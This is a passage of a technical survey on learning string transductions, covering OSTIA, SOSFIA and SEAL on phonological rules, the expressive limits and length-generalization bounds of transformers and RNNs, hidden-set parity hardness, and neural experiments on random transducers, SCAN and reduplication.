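The learner may also have to find out which sounds belong on the tier. Markowska's doctoral defense, *Learning Phonological Transductions from Sparse Data over Structured Representations*, describes a method that removes a sound only if the data provide two separate pieces of evidence that it is irrelevant. Given 265 Turkish pairs, the method removed the consonants from the tier for front and back vowels, except for the sound of *y*, which it may keep for lack of evidence. Keeping an unnecessary sound on the tier makes the machine larger, but the machine is still correct.

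### What real word lists leave out

Ordinary vocabulary lacks many of the strings that these guarantees require, because real languages forbid some sequences of sounds. A vocabulary may also be too small. When OSTIA failed to learn English flapping, Gildea and Jurafsky noted that the necessary sample may be several times larger than the vocabulary of any language. Stronger assumptions don't remove the need for forbidden strings. For example, *Learning from Small Data* (Markowska 2025) lists *kkm* among its examples for an English rule.

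Gildea and Jurafsky's changes to OSTIA, described earlier, each build in an assumption about language. Alignment builds in faithfulness (sounds tend to stay as they are), phonetic features build in community (similar sounds behave alike), and arrows that refer back to earlier letters build in context (rules depend on neighboring sounds).

Alignment alone, which gave a flapping machine of the right size, also worked for several rules at once. Gildea and Jurafsky combined flapping with one rule that inserts t and another that deletes t. From 12,500 words, the aligned learner found a machine with five states, the fewest possible for this combination. From 50,000 words, it made mistakes on 0.04% of test words. It did less well on a rule that deletes r between a vowel and a consonant. From 12,500 words, it found a machine with three states, again the fewest possible, but from 50,000 it returned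 one with 35.

OSTIA probably loses its general guarantee in exchange for these gains. Chandlee and colleagues believe that OSTIA no longer learns every subsequential function when it uses alignment. As we saw, the guarantee now holds only if the alignment never places a sound too late.

Chandlee and colleagues tested ISLFLA on artificial words, using a single letter for each class of sounds, such as all voiced obstruents. The algorithm learned the correct machine for German final devoicing, Dutch vowel insertion, Greek consonant deletion, and English flapping. Their version of flapping omits the r's that may come between the stressed vowel and the t. Gildea and Jurafsky's version allows any number of r's, so it isn't input strictly local for any k.

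### Learning one feature at a time

Markowska and Heinz build the community assumption into the learner. They describe each sound by features, such as whether it is nasal or a consonant, and learn a separate transducer for each feature of the output. One of their examples is the English rule that makes a vowel nasal before a nasal consonant. The rule changes only one of the 22 features they use, so the transducers for the other 21 just copy each feature's value from the input.

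To predict nasality in the output, the learner first uses only nasality in the input. This fails as soon as it compares *man*, whose vowel becomes nasal, with the artificial word *mtn*, which stays the same, because both inputs have the pattern nasal, not nasal, nasal. The learner therefore adds a second feature, whether each sound is a consonant. The inputs now contain only three kinds of sound: nasal consonants, other consonants and vowels. The transducer needs states only for these three kinds, not for every sound of English.

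Markowska measured how many pairs SOSFIA needs to recover the exact machine, on average, when the sample comes in random batches. For the English rule, the full sample consists of all 18,278 nonempty words of up to three sounds over an alphabet of 26. The other rules use k = 3 and only seven sounds. The last two columns show results with a separate k for each feature and with the words read from right to left:

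| Rule | SOSFIA on whole sounds | SOSFIA on features | Features, own k, right to left | SEAL, same settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English vowel nasalization | 6,157 | 188 | 44 | 15 |
| Yawelmani vowel shortening | 16,583 | 952 | 164 | 20 |
| Chukchi vowel insertion | 17,181 | 2,467 | 2,412 | 672 |
| Polish devoicing and vowel raising | 15,169 | 8,235 | 8,068 | 104 |

Features help most when a rule changes only one of them. The Chukchi rule inserts a whole vowel, which affects every feature, so no transducer can simply copy its input. Reading direction matters because many rules depend on what comes next. A machine that applies the final-d rule from right to left starts at the end of the word, so it never has to hold back a d.

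### Solving for the outputs

The last column of the table is for SEAL (String Equation Adaptive Learner), which Markowska introduced to learn more from each example. SEAL assumes the same diagram as SOSFIA but treats every unknown output as a variable, so each example becomes an equation. Heinz (2024) developed this equation-based approach with Rémi Eyraud and Dakotah Lambert in *Learning String Transductions by Solving Equations*.

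The seven pairs that misled OSTIA are enough to show how this works. Let A be what the arrow from START to D writes, B what the arrow from D back to D writes, and F the final output of D. The pairs for d and dd give

AF = t

ABF = dt

By the first equation, A is either empty or t. The output for dn is dn, which also begins with A, so A must be empty and F must be t. The second equation then gives B = d, which is correct. OSTIA failed without the example ddn, but it is unnecessary here because the diagram already shows that d and dd lead to the same state.

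SOSFIA has the same diagram but would not reach this conclusion. It uses only the outputs for inputs beginning with dd, from which it gets dt, and would put all of dt on the arrow. The machine would then turn dd into dtt, contradicting an example in the sample. Markowska and Heinz note that, strictly speaking, SOSFIA does not return a machine when its required sample is missing.

A stronger assumption thus reduces the data needed in principle, but the reduction in practice depends on the algorithm. On the Polish rules, SOSFIA needed nearly eighty times as many pairs as SEAL. However, SEAL's figures exclude the work of finding the values of k and choosing the features, because Markowska reused both from the earlier tests.

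It is still unclear exactly which samples are sufficient to solve the equations. Lambert conjectured that a sample is sufficient if, whenever one arrow can follow another, some example uses the two in succession. The same inputs would then suffice for every function with that diagram. Heinz reports that a colleague found a counterexample, so even a sample that covers every such pair of arrows can leave an output undetermined.

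Markowska also tried SEAL on five small data sets adapted from linguistics textbooks, with between 14 and 132 pairs each. SEAL found a machine that fit each data set, and four of the five machines also generalized beyond the examples. The exception was the machine for Lumasaaba, a language of Uganda, where SEAL had to infer four interacting rules from 14 pairs.

Even the successful machines contain arrows that no example uses. SEAL assumes that such an arrow copies its letter, which can be wrong when the machine has not yet written an earlier letter. If no example of the final-d rule had an n after a d, a left-to-right machine would write only n on that arrow, turning dn into n.

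## What transformers can represent and how much data pins them down

SOSFIA and SEAL learn quickly because they start with a diagram of states. A neural network has no such diagram, but its architecture still limits what it can compute. Any target function therefore raises three separate questions: whether some setting of the weights computes it, whether the examples rule out every other function the network could compute, and whether training finds the right weights.

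Some transformers can't compute the final-d rule from left to right with any weights, so more data would not help. Other functions are easy to represent, and seventy random examples determine them, but gradient descent with a little noise would almost certainly fail to find them.

### Recurrent networks as finite-state machines

A recurrent network can represent every subsequential function, because its list of numbers can record which state a transducer is in. For the final-d rule, let (1, 0) stand for "nothing waiting" and (0, 1) for "d waiting". Each letter then corresponds to a matrix that multiplies the current state, written as a column:

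```
d:        0 0        n and t:  1 1
          1 1                  0 0
```

The matrix for d turns either state into (0, 1), and the matrix for n and t turns either state into (1, 0). The output depends only on the state and the next letter, so a small extra layer can look it up in a table.

An ordinary recurrent network uses the same weights for every letter. It can still simulate the transducer if it has one unit for each pair of a state and a letter. Each unit receives a 1 when the transducer is in its state and a 1 when its letter is read, and it switches on only if the total exceeds 1.5, which requires both. The active unit then determines the next state. A transducer with n states and k letters needs nk units, so the final-d rule needs six. As long as the units switch fully on or off, the simulation stays exact for words of any length.

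### What attention can compute

A transformer uses attention heads to gather information from other positions in the word, rather than keeping a running state. In the simplest model, called hard attention, each head selects the one position that scores highest.

*Transformers as Transducers* (Strobl, Angluin and colleagues, 2024) identifies which string functions such models compute. Each position writes a string of limited length, so the output can be longer or shorter than the input. If heads can look to the left or the right but the models can't do arithmetic on positions, they compute exactly the aperiodic rational functions, whose machines never count in cycles. For a deterministic machine, this means that after enough repetitions of any string, one more doesn't change the state.

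The final-d rule is aperiodic. A hard-attention transformer can compute it by having each d attend to the letters on its right and output t if there are none. Moving the last letter to the front is also aperiodic, although no subsequential transducer can do it. A hard-attention transformer can do it by copying the last letter into the first position and filling every other position with the letter to its left. But devoicing a final d only after an even number of n's is not aperiodic, because every additional n switches the state, so a hard-attention transformer can't compute it. Hard-attention transformers can therefore compute some functions that are not subsequential, but not every subsequential function.

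Strobl and colleagues also studied stronger models. A model that can do arithmetic on positions can copy and reverse words. If a head can also average over all positions that tie for the highest score, the model can write a word once for each of its letters, so dnt becomes dntdntdnt.

Real transformers use soft attention, which takes a weighted average over all visible positions. Li and Cotterell (2025) analyzed soft-attention transformers with fixed precision, where every number in the computation comes from one finite set. Their models have no position codes, the extra inputs that most transformers use to mark each letter's position, and each position attends only to earlier ones. They proved that these transformers recognize exactly the languages of automata whose only loops are arrows from a state directly back to itself.

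Fixed precision has this effect because an attention head can't count very far. Once enough earlier positions match its query, its sums overflow and further matches make no difference. The model can therefore represent only facts about the past such as "there was an a" or "there was a b after an a". Such a fact stays true once it becomes true, so the model can't return to a state it has left.

This rules out parity, which asks whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. A parity machine has to switch back and forth between two states with every 1 it reads. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) shows that the same limit applies to models that write output at every position. It also notes that these models can't test at the end of a word whether the last letter was an a.

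The model therefore cannot compute the final-d rule from left to right, because the rule's machine alternates between "nothing waiting" and "d waiting". It can compute the rule from right to left, because it only has to change a d that has no letter before it, and the state changes just once, after the first letter. It can also compute the function from the previous section that changes every b after an a, because the state changes only at the first a. That function was not strictly local for any window, so neither class contains the other.

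A transformer can compute the final-d rule from left to right if it has some information about position. Henry and colleagues add local heads, which attend only to the last W positions. With L layers, the model can track the last L·W letters as well as its permanent facts. One layer with a window of one is enough to detect whether the previous letter was a d.

### Adding a recurrent state to a transformer

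Local heads do not help with parity, because the relevant letters can be any distance apart. Mohri (2026), in *Rational Transductors*, adds a recurrent state to the transformer instead. (The "rational" in the name refers to automata with numerical weights, not to relations between strings.) A separate part of the model keeps a list of numbers h and multiplies it by a matrix for each letter:

h_t = M(x_t) · h_(t−1)

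Every layer of the transformer receives h through its own learned weights. For parity, h has two entries, which the matrix for 0 leaves unchanged and the matrix for 1 swaps. Mohri proves that this design can simulate any deterministic finite automaton, with one entry for each state. The design can't recognize every context-free language, because it has no unlimited stack for tracking nested brackets.

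Ordinary recurrent networks are slow to train because each state must be computed from the one before it. Here the computation is a product of matrices, and the multiplications can be grouped in any way. Parallel hardware can multiply neighboring pairs, then pairs of the results, and so on, so a word of 1,000 letters takes about ten rounds.

The matrices also have to be learned. Mohri proves that training only the final readout and leaving the matrices random would in principle be enough if h had as many entries as there are possible inputs. For binary strings of up to ten letters, that is 2,047 entries, while with trained matrices h needs only two entries for parity.

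Mohri trained small models on strings of length 40 to count the 1s modulo 5. At length 1,000, the new model was still right about 99% of the time, and its few errors came from rounding. An ordinary transformer's accuracy fell to about 20%, which is chance. In another experiment, the models learned to add numbers with 10 to 40 digits. The new model added 1,000-digit numbers without a mistake, but the transformer got no 100-digit sums right.

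These comparisons favor the new model. The transformer learned a separate code for each position, so the codes for positions beyond the training length kept their random starting values. Mohri also chose the type of matrix to suit each task. For counting, the matrices could only rotate the state, which preserves information indefinitely. For addition, they worked like the transition table of a probabilistic automaton, which suits a carry that switches on and off. As with SOSFIA, the success depends partly on what the designer already knew about the target.

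### When two transformers must agree

A transformer that can represent the target and fits all the examples may still be wrong on longer words. Henry and colleagues ask how many training words, and of what length, are enough to rule out such errors for fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings.

The teacher is the transformer that computes the target, and the student is the one that learns it. A difference automaton built from the two reads a word and records whether their outputs have differed at any position so far. Because neither transformer can return to an earlier state, the difference automaton can't either. Once it has recorded a difference, it stays in that state permanently.

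For example, suppose the teacher writes 1 once a word has begun with a and later contained a b, while the student also requires another a after that b. Each writes 0 until its condition is met. Their outputs never differ on a word that begins with b, but on a word that begins with a, they differ at the first b. The longest chain of state changes has two steps, and the shortest word that reveals the difference is ab.

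In general, the shortest word that reveals a difference between the student and the teacher must change the state with every letter. If some letter left the state unchanged, we could delete it and get a shorter word that still reveals the difference. The word therefore can't be longer than the longest chain. If that chain has length at most C, a student that agrees with the teacher on every word of up to C letters agrees with it on all words.

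Henry and colleagues give two formulas for C, and the smaller value applies. One grows linearly with the number of layers but exponentially with the width of each attention head. The other does not depend on width:

C = (rL + s)! / ((rL)! · s!)

L is the number of layers in the student, s is the number of letters in the alphabet, and r is the number of equal values at which a head's sum overflows. With two letters, two layers and r = 2, C is 15, but r = 2 means far coarser arithmetic than any real network uses. With r = 1,000, the formula gives about two million.

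### More words or longer words

A learner rarely sees every word up to some length, so Henry and colleagues also consider random samples. They draw training words uniformly from all words of up to K letters. To reach an error rate of at most ε on new words from the same distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

N ≥ (B ln|F| + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε

training words, where |F| is the number of values that the arithmetic allows. This resembles the earlier bound for automata, which used the logarithm of the number of candidates. Here B plays the role of the number of weights that have to be right, and each of them can take |F| values.

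The size of B depends on how the learner chooses among the student's weight settings that fit the data. If it may return any of them, B is the total number of weights, which grows with the square of the student's width. A second learner, Guess & Check, draws weights at random until they fit, which favors functions that many weight settings compute. When a small teacher fits inside a large student, only some of the student's weights matter and the rest can take any value. For Guess & Check, the main term in B therefore grows with the student's width times the teacher's. If the student is 512 numbers wide and the teacher 16, this term is about 32 times smaller than if it grew with the square of the student's width.

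The sample bound applies only to words of up to K letters. To extend it to longer words, Henry and colleagues ask how much of any eventual difference is already visible at length K:

1. Let q be the probability that the student and teacher would eventually differ on an endless random word.
2. Until the difference automaton reaches a state it can't leave, each letter moves it forward with probability at least 1/s. It can move forward at most C times.
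3. Let a(K) be the probability of at least C successes in K independent trials, each with success probability 1/s. Of the words that would eventually reveal a difference, at least a share a(K) do so within K letters.
4. The two transformers therefore differ on at least q·a(K) of the words of length K. More than (s − 1)/s of the training distribution consists of words of exactly this length.
5. The sample bound limits the error on the training distribution, and so it also limits q.

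The result is a single bound on the error for words drawn up to any length of K or more:

error ≤ s/(s − 1) · (B ln|F| + 3 ln(2/δ)) / (N · a(K))

The number of words, N, and the visible share, a(K), appear as a product, so longer words can make up for fewer words. Consider two letters and C = 15. For example, the teacher might write 1 once a word contains fifteen a's, while the student always writes 0. A random word reveals this difference only if it has at least fifteen a's, which happens with probability exactly a(K). In the table below, the base sample is the number of words that the bound would require if training words were endlessly long:

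| Training length K | Share of random words with at least fifteen a's | Words needed, in base samples | Letters needed, for each word in the base sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| 15 | 0.003% | 32,768 | 491,520 |
| 16 | 0.03% | 3,855 | 61,681 |
| 20 | 2.1% | 48.3 | 966 |
| 25 | 21.2% | 4.7 | 118 |
| 30 | 57.2% | 1.75 | 52 |
| 37 | 90.6% | 1.10 | 41 |

At length 15, only one word in 32,768 consists entirely of a's. Doubling the length reduces the required number of words by a factor of almost 19,000. Beyond that, extra length helps little, and the total number of letters is lowest at length 37. In general, words of length s·C give an error bound at most twice the best achievable with the same number of letters.

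Henry and colleagues also construct a family of functions and input distributions for which the error can't fall much faster than the formula's upper bound, so these functions can't be learned from far less data than the formula gives. The product of N and a(K) also appears in this lower bound on the error.

Local heads weaken the guarantee. If the model stores the last R letters, the difference automaton might not advance until it reads a particular sequence of R + 1 letters. With a three-letter alphabet and R = 1, the guaranteed chance of progress falls from one in three for every letter to one in nine for every two letters.

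### The length threshold and characteristic samples

A characteristic sample also has to contain long enough words. In the example with fifteen a's, the smallest transducer has sixteen states, and any sufficient sample must include a word with at least fifteen a's, because otherwise the data would also fit the function that always writes 0. Characteristic and random samples therefore need words of similar length, but a characteristic sample can be chosen to include the word of fifteen a's, while a random sample of 15-letter words needs tens of thousands of words before it is likely to include it.

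The length of the words in a characteristic sample need be at most a few times the number of states in the target, and words of up to three letters were enough for the final-d rule. The threshold C depends on the student as well as the target, so it can be large even when the target is simple.

As we saw, no finite sample rules out every other subsequential function, so a characteristic sample is sufficient only for a particular learner. But a transformer with fixed size and precision can compute only finitely many functions, so a finite sample can rule out all the wrong ones. Any student that fits all words of up to C letters is then correct, regardless of how it found its weights. With a two-letter alphabet and C = 15, there are 65,535 such words, including the empty one.

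### Experiments with trained transformers

Henry and colleagues tested their predictions on transformers trained by gradient descent with ordinary 32-bit numbers. They used three families of tasks, each with a parameter k that controls the difficulty:

- In the alternating tasks, the model has to detect whether a word begins with a and has at least k blocks of a's and b's. For example, aabba has three blocks.
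- In the alphabet tasks, it has to detect whether all k letters have appeared.
- In the induction tasks, it has to list the letters that have already followed the current letter earlier in the word. These models also had a local head.

They trained each model from ten random starts and tested it on 2,000 longer words, often five times the training length. A word counted as correct only if every output in it was correct. They discarded every run that did not fit its training data perfectly, since the theorems assume a perfect fit. The results therefore don't show how often training fails to reach a perfect fit.

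Harder tasks, which need larger teachers, required more training words and longer ones. Using longer words also reduced the number needed, as the theory predicts. When the alphabet task has 15 letters, a random word of length 15 has about a 1 in 335,000 chance of containing all of them. It takes about 50 random letters on average for every letter to appear.

The student's size mattered much less than the bounds suggest, although some students were too small for their task. On the alternating tasks, models with fewer than k − 1 layers never fit their training data, which agrees with an earlier theorem that such models can't represent these tasks.

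The experiments support the trade-off qualitatively but not its exact numbers. For real networks, r and |F| are so large that the bounds would require enormous samples. Neither idealized learner describes gradient descent. Guess & Check favors functions that many weight settings compute, a tendency researchers also attribute to training, but gradient descent generalizes better on some simpler problems.

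### Transformers that can count

Fixed precision makes C finite and computable. Researchers also study transformers whose attention becomes more precise as words get longer, which lets them count without limit. Such a model can tell whether a word has more a's than b's, which no finite automaton can do. A simple programming language called C-RASP describes what these transformers compute. Its programs count the earlier positions that have some property and compare the totals.

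Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that an idealized learner eventually generalizes to all lengths on the languages that C-RASP can define. As with identification in the limit, the proof gives no bound on how long the training words must be. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) that no algorithm can compute such a bound from the size of a C-RASP program, even for programs with only two levels of counting, so the required length grows faster than any computable function.

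Their proof uses the fact that a computable limit would let us decide whether two programs are equivalent, by computing the limit and testing both programs on every word up to that length. But C-RASP programs can encode equations between whole numbers. The number of times each letter occurs in a word gives the value of one variable, and the program accepts the word only if these values satisfy all the equations. It accepts no words exactly when the equations have no solution. Deciding whether a solution exists is Hilbert's tenth problem, which no algorithm can solve. So no algorithm can decide whether a C-RASP program is equivalent to one that rejects everything, just as none can decide equivalence for rational relations.

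For fixed-precision transformers, Yang and colleagues prove that words of exponential length are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. Their bound is hard to compare directly with that of Henry and colleagues, because Yang and colleagues measure size by the length of a program, while Henry and colleagues use the number and width of layers.

Particular tasks may need far shorter words than the worst case requires. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30 digits could add 60-digit numbers. More data made little difference beyond a certain point, and larger models still needed longer examples.

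*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that decides whether any given regular language is in C-RASP. It runs in time polynomial in the number of different effects that words can have on the states of the language's automaton. The algorithm repeatedly factors out one unlimited counter from the language's algebraic structure. The language is in C-RASP if what remains eventually fits into a single counter, and is not if the algorithm reaches a point before that where nothing more can be factored out.

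The test has to distinguish between very similar languages, such as the set of all words built from the pieces ab and bbaa and the set of all words built from ab and aabb. Yang and colleagues trained transformers on words of up to 50 letters from each language and evaluated them on words of up to 150. The results on the two languages were very different, and no earlier theory could explain the difference.

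The difference comes from counting. In the first language, a program can keep a running total of a's minus b's. Each piece bbaa takes the total from 0 to −1, then to −2, and then back to 0. Every b that brings the total to −1 must therefore be followed by one that brings it to −2. The program can count both kinds of b and check that the first count always equals the second or exceeds it by one, and that the two are equal whenever an a brings the total back to 0.

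In the second language, both pieces raise the total from 0 to 1, but only aabb then raises it to 2. The difference between the two counts can therefore grow without limit, even in correct words. The model instead has to track which of the two steps happened most recently. C-RASP can't do this in general, even though a finite automaton needs only two states for it.

### A small function that is hard to find

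Even when a network can represent the target and the data determine it, training may not find the right weights. Suppose the inputs are 60-bit strings and someone has secretly chosen a set of positions. The output is 1 if the number of 1s at those positions is odd, and 0 otherwise.

A small subsequential transducer can compute this function. It reads the bits from left to right, tracks its position and the parity so far, and writes the answer as its final output. It needs at most 121 states, one for the start and two for each position. The recurrent network described above could simulate it with about 240 units.

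It takes few examples to determine the hidden set. There are 2^60 possible sets, and each wrong one fits a random example with probability 1/2, so after 70 random examples the expected number of wrong sets that still fit is below 1/1,000. The right set is also easy to compute, because each example gives one linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves all 70 equations in a fraction of a second.

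Gradient descent works from averages over examples, and these averages contain almost no information about the hidden set. Kearns introduced the statistical-query model in 1993 to analyze learners of this type. A statistical-query learner never sees individual examples. It can query the average of any quantity that depends on the input x and output y and lies between −1 and 1, and each answer is accurate to within a tolerance τ.

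To see why such a learner has trouble with hidden-set parity, write the output as y = 1 or y = −1. Any quantity that the learner asks about then has the form

g(x) + y · h(x)

where h(x) lies between −1 and 1. Only the average of y·h(x) depends on the hidden set. On uniformly random inputs, the parities of two different sets agree exactly half the time, so they are uncorrelated. It follows that if we compute the average of y·h(x) for every possible set, the squares of these averages add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² sets can therefore have an average larger than τ in size. For all the others, the average of g(x) alone is an acceptable answer, and it contains no information about the set.

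With τ = 0.01, each question can rule out at most 10,000 sets. Ruling out nearly all of the 2^60 sets would take about 115 trillion questions.

A step of gradient descent asks one such question for each weight. If f(x) is the network's output and training minimizes the squared error, the slope for a weight w is the average of

2(f(x) − y) · ∂f/∂w

The hidden set affects only the term with y, which measures the correlation between the parity and ∂f/∂w. This correlation is tiny for almost every set. If the noise in training is larger than the correlation, the network takes practically the same steps whichever set is correct. Training a network with a million weights for a million steps gives a trillion measurements of such correlations, less than 1% of the number required.

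The argument applies only to gradients that are noisy or have been averaged and rounded. Abbe and Sandon showed in 2020 that gradient descent on single examples with precise arithmetic can carry out any efficient learning algorithm, including elimination, if the network is specially designed for it, which ordinary networks are not. The argument is also narrower than the cryptographic results described earlier, which cover every efficient learner, but it doesn't depend on any unproved assumption about codes.

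The difficulty comes from the number of uncorrelated candidates. If the learner knows the hidden set has three positions, only 34,220 sets are possible, and four questions would satisfy the bound. If it knows the set contains every position, the only candidate is the ordinary parity function.

It also depends on the inputs being uniformly random. Sixty chosen examples, each with a single 1 in a different position, would reveal the set, because the output is 1 exactly when the position of the 1 is in the set. On these inputs, the parities of different sets can be correlated. Two sets that differ in one position agree on 59 of the 60 examples, so averages over the examples can show which positions matter.

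## Training networks on randomly generated transducers

Hidden-set parity shows that gradient descent can fail on a small transducer, but that function is especially hard. To see how networks do on transducers that nobody designed, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) generated 2,800 of them at random and trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) on examples from each. LSTMs are recurrent networks with gates that control what they store and forget.

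The aim was to test whether networks can learn compositional functions, which build the output for a whole from the outputs for its parts. For strings, the strictest version requires f(xy) = f(x)f(y) for all x and y. The final-d rule doesn't meet this requirement, because d gives t and n gives n, but dn gives dn, not tn. Only transducers with one state and no final output meet it. Valvoda and colleagues therefore use a wider definition that takes the state into account. While reading xy, a machine writes its output for x, then its output for y starting from the state that x leads to. Every subsequential transducer is compositional in this sense, so random ones can serve as test cases.

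### How the study worked

The transducers have an input alphabet of 10 letters and an output alphabet of 30. For each state and input letter, a program chose the next state and an output letter uniformly at random. It then minimized each transducer and discarded duplicates. The sample has 100 transducers at each multiple of ten from 10 to 100 states. It also has 100 at each other size from 21 to 39, because accuracy had dropped in that range in early trials.

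The program generated examples by walking through each machine from the start state, choosing among the available transitions with equal probability. In a final state, where a word may end, stopping was one of the options. The program rejected walks of more than 50 steps and collected 20,000 different input-output pairs per machine. For machines with 29 to 39 states, the researchers also used sets of 40,000. They trained on a random 80% of each set and tested on the rest.

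Each network was an encoder-decoder in which one LSTM read the whole input before a second LSTM generated the output. Attention gave the second LSTM access to every position of the input.

### A threshold near 400 examples

Most networks got either nearly all of their test words right or nearly none. The best predictor of success was transition coverage, the number of training examples that pass through each transition. Networks generalized well if at least about 400 examples passed through every transition. Below that level, the great majority failed. The few that got some words right had enough examples of the transitions near the start.

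Larger machines were harder to learn, partly because the same data gives fewer examples of each transition. A 40-state machine with 10 input letters has 400 transitions. If the training words average ten letters, 16,000 words use transitions 160,000 times, an average of 400 uses per transition, with fewer for the less common ones. This estimate roughly matches the results in *Learning Transductions to Test Systematic Compositionality*, an earlier draft by the same researchers, where accuracy fell to nearly zero between 20 and 40 states.

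The all-or-nothing pattern may come partly from how the study measured accuracy. If a word counts only when its whole output is correct, a gradual improvement in per-letter accuracy would look like a sudden jump. On ten-letter words, a network that gets each letter right 70% of the time scores about 3%, compared with 35% at 90% per letter and 90% at 99% per letter.

The threshold of 400 also depends on the network. When Valvoda and colleagues enlarged the hidden layers from 200 to 300 units, the networks succeeded with lower coverage. There is no reason to expect the same threshold for a transformer or for an LSTM of another size.

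### What the random machines leave out

The published sampling procedure generates only Mealy machines, which Papazov and Flammarion also study. Every transition writes exactly one letter and there are no final outputs, so the output is always as long as the input and the machine never has to delay writing a letter. The sample therefore could not have included the final-d rule, and the results cover only part of the subsequential class.

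In the draft, Valvoda and colleagues also allowed transitions with empty output in half of the machines. Average accuracy was 35% for these machines and 47% for the others. An empty output breaks the match between positions in the input and the output, so the network, like OSTIA, has to work out which input letter produced which output letter.

Random machines are also not the hardest to learn, since random sampling is very unlikely to produce the decryption automata from Kearns and Valiant's proofs. *Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (2026) presents an efficient method for learning random automata, so success on a random sample does not rule out hardness in the worst case.

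Finally, the study did not measure length generalization. The test words were new, but they came from the same random walks as the training words, so their lengths followed the same distribution.

### An uneven comparison with OSTIA

Valvoda and colleagues also ran OSTIA as a baseline, but gave it only 1,000 pairs per machine because its running time is cubic. With 20,000 pairs, it had not finished any data set after three days. According to the draft, OSTIA's accuracy on 1,000 pairs never exceeded 1%, while the networks, with at least sixteen times as much training data, reached almost 100%.

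The networks would probably have failed on 1,000 pairs too. Even a ten-state machine has 100 transitions, and 1,000 ten-letter words use each one only about 100 times, below the threshold of 400.

OSTIA was also at a disadvantage because its guarantee covers only total functions. A machine with a non-final state computes a partial function, since it has no output for words that end in that state. OSTIA's slowness may also be partly due to the implementation. The open-source version took about five hours on 1,000 pairs, whereas Gildea and Jurafsky's modified version merged states for 50,000 words in under five minutes. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method learns more from the same examples.

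### Coverage and characteristic samples

Transition coverage resembles the requirement for a characteristic sample because both require examples that use every transition. A characteristic sample must also include particular examples that distinguish states from one another, which coverage doesn't measure because it only counts how many examples use each transition.

The eight pairs from which OSTIA learned the final-d rule have very low coverage. Five cross the arrow for d from the start state, and only one or two cross each of the other five arrows. OSTIA doesn't need repetition, because one pair is enough to rule out a merge. But coverage alone is not enough for OSTIA either, since it returns the wrong machine when ddn is removed, even though the remaining seven pairs still cross all six arrows.

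A sample with high coverage can also contain too little information for any learner to identify the target. For example, the earlier rule changes a final d to t except after n. The words in a sample could cross each arrow of the rule's three-state machine thousands of times without any of them ending in nd. The sample would then also fit the ordinary rule, which changes every final d to t.

In the machines that Valvoda and colleagues sampled, two states that can read the same input letter write different output letters for it with probability 29/30. Almost any continuation therefore distinguishes the two states, so a sample that crosses every transition hundreds of times will almost certainly contain the distinguishing examples too. The experiment can't show whether the network needs the transition coverage or the distinguishing examples.

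Machines with fewer output letters would be a better test. The generator in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) uses only two, so two states give the same output for any given input letter about half the time. But that study does not test learning from examples alone, because its transformers receive the machine's whole transition table in their input.

### SCAN, a large machine that is easy to learn

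Lake and Baroni published the SCAN data set in 2018 to test compositionality. It pairs simple commands with sequences of actions, such as *walk twice* with WALK WALK. Valvoda and colleagues calculated that a subsequential transducer for SCAN needs 7,728 states, while their largest random transducer had 100. Yet their networks learned SCAN almost perfectly from a random split of the data.

Coverage can't explain this. A machine with 7,728 states has at least 7,727 transitions, and no SCAN command is longer than nine words. About 16,000 training commands therefore cross each transition fewer than 20 times on average, which is less than a twentieth of the threshold.

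The machine is so large mainly because of the word *after*. The command *walk after jump* means JUMP WALK, so a machine that reads from left to right has to store the first phrase until it has written the output for the second. SCAN has 102 such phrases, and the machine needs a separate set of states for many of them, even though it translates the second phrase the same way each time.

SCAN comes from a small synchronous context-free grammar, whose rules build an input and its output together. A single rule covers every command of the form "X after Y" by writing the actions for Y and then those for X. Valvoda and colleagues suggest that the size of this grammar is a better measure of how hard the task is for a network than the number of states. They also suggest counting how many examples use each rule. Nearly half of SCAN's 20,910 commands contain *after*, so a random 80% of the commands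 includes about 8,300 examples of this rule.

The draft offers a slightly different explanation, that a transducer with repeated parts is easier to learn. The two explanations are hard to separate because a grammar that reuses a rule in many places produces a transducer with many copies of the same part.

Having a short description of any kind may also be enough to make SCAN easier to learn than the random machines. SCAN's rules fit on half a page, while a description of a random 40-state machine usually can't be much shorter than a full list of its 400 arbitrary destinations and outputs. A general bias toward simple functions, like the one that *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* reports, would therefore also favor SCAN.

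One data set isn't enough to decide among these explanations. A better test would generate many synchronous grammars at random, convert them into transducers where possible, and train networks on examples from each. If success depends on grammar size, the number of examples per rule should predict it even when the number per transition doesn't. Including simple functions that have no small grammar, such as division by a large number, would show whether grammars matter in themselves or only because they are short descriptions.

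### Copying parts of words and whole words

Experiments on reduplication provide another exception to the coverage rule. Reduplication is the copying of all or part of a word, as in Indonesian *wanita* ("woman"), which becomes *wanita-wanita* ("women"). Nelson, Dolatian and colleagues (2020), in *Probing RNN Encoder-Decoder Generalization of Subregular Functions using Reduplication*, trained encoder-decoders on 7,000 artificial words and tested them on 3,000 others. They used simple recurrent networks and GRUs (gated recurrent units, which resemble LSTMs), with and without attention. These are the shares of correct test words in a language with 26 sounds and words of 3 to 15 sounds:

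| Task | Simple network | GRU | Simple network with attention | GRU with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the first two syllables | 0% | 23.4% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Copy the whole word | 0% | 21.1% | 98.5% | 99.5% |

A subsequential transducer can copy the first two syllables if their length is limited, but it needs a very large number of states because it must store the opening until it has written it again. If 21 of the 26 sounds are consonants, there are 11,025 openings of the form consonant, vowel, consonant, vowel, and each needs its own state. The 7,000 training words can't include all of these openings, yet the networks with attention were almost perfect.

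No one-way transducer can copy whole words of unlimited length, but the networks with attention learned to do this about as easily. As they wrote each sound in both copies, their attention pointed to the matching sound in the input. Nelson and colleagues compare this to a two-way transducer, which needs only a few states to copy whole words. The number of states in a one-way transducer is therefore a poor measure of how hard a pattern is for these networks to learn.

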